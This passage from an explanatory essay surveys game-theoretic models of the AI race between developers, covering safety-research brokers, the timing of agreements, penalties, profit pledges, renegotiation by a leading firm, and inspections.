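Alignment research can also make AI more capable. Kapelko proves, in a simplified version of the model, that if too much of the funded work does this, the broker can't make AI safe before the leading developer deploys it, however many deals it arranges. In a stricter calculation, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed for safety by at most about 29 percent, but if even a little of the work improves capabilities, doubling can eventually cut the leader's time to deployment by nearly half. A big enough broker would then speed up AI more than safety. Governments could also bypass the broker by funding national programmes.

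### Signing early or late

All the remedies are hard to time. Early in a race, the danger may be too small for anyone to choose to hold back. Later, the leader may be past the point of no return in Fudenberg and Koh's model, after which pausing is no longer in its interest.

Suppose the gain from winning starts at 16 and grows by half each year, while the cost of catastrophe starts at 5 and doubles each year. The cost overtakes the gain only in the fifth year, so an agreement that relies on fear alone will come too late if the leader passes the point of no return in the fourth. An agreement made at the start would need penalties. They would have to exceed 11 at first and 16 after two years, but only 1 after four, and none would be needed after that. If the cost grows faster, then, enforcement is needed only until the danger is great enough to hold the agreement together.

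Firms have some reason to sign before they feel that danger. Bova and colleagues point out that enormous profits look like a remote possibility early on, so a firm that pledges them gives up little expected income. Firms also don't yet know whether they will be ahead.

The leader may regret signing once it knows its position. If it is 0.25 ahead of one rival with an enmity of 0.5, its AI is only 50 percent safe without a clause, and its payoff is 0.5. If it considers donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, pledging the whole prize raises its payoff to 0.6, so it prefers that clause to none. But pledging 62.5 percent would be enough for complete safety and would raise its payoff to 0.75, so it will want to renegotiate. A leader that is 0.5 ahead is already completely safe without a clause and would rather leave. Its departure does no harm in the model, but a real leader could leave because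 it overestimated its own safety.

Inspections raise a similar problem, because they can calm rivals early on but provoke a last-minute sprint when they reveal that one side is about to win. Tan therefore wants to combine them with a shared prize. Rivals could agree on both well before they agree to slow down, which would let them prepare inspections while secrecy was less valuable. They could also tie the slowdown to measured capabilities instead of a date, so they wouldn't have to guess when the danger would arrive.

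The parties to an agreement may have to sign it before they know whether the prize for winning or the cost of catastrophe is growing faster. If they build strong enforcement and the cost of catastrophe turns out to grow faster, they will have spent money on penalties they no longer need. If they rely on trust and the prize turns out to grow faster, the agreement will collapse when the prize is largest. Beginning with enforcement and relaxing it later is safer, as long as the penalties don't themselves risk war.
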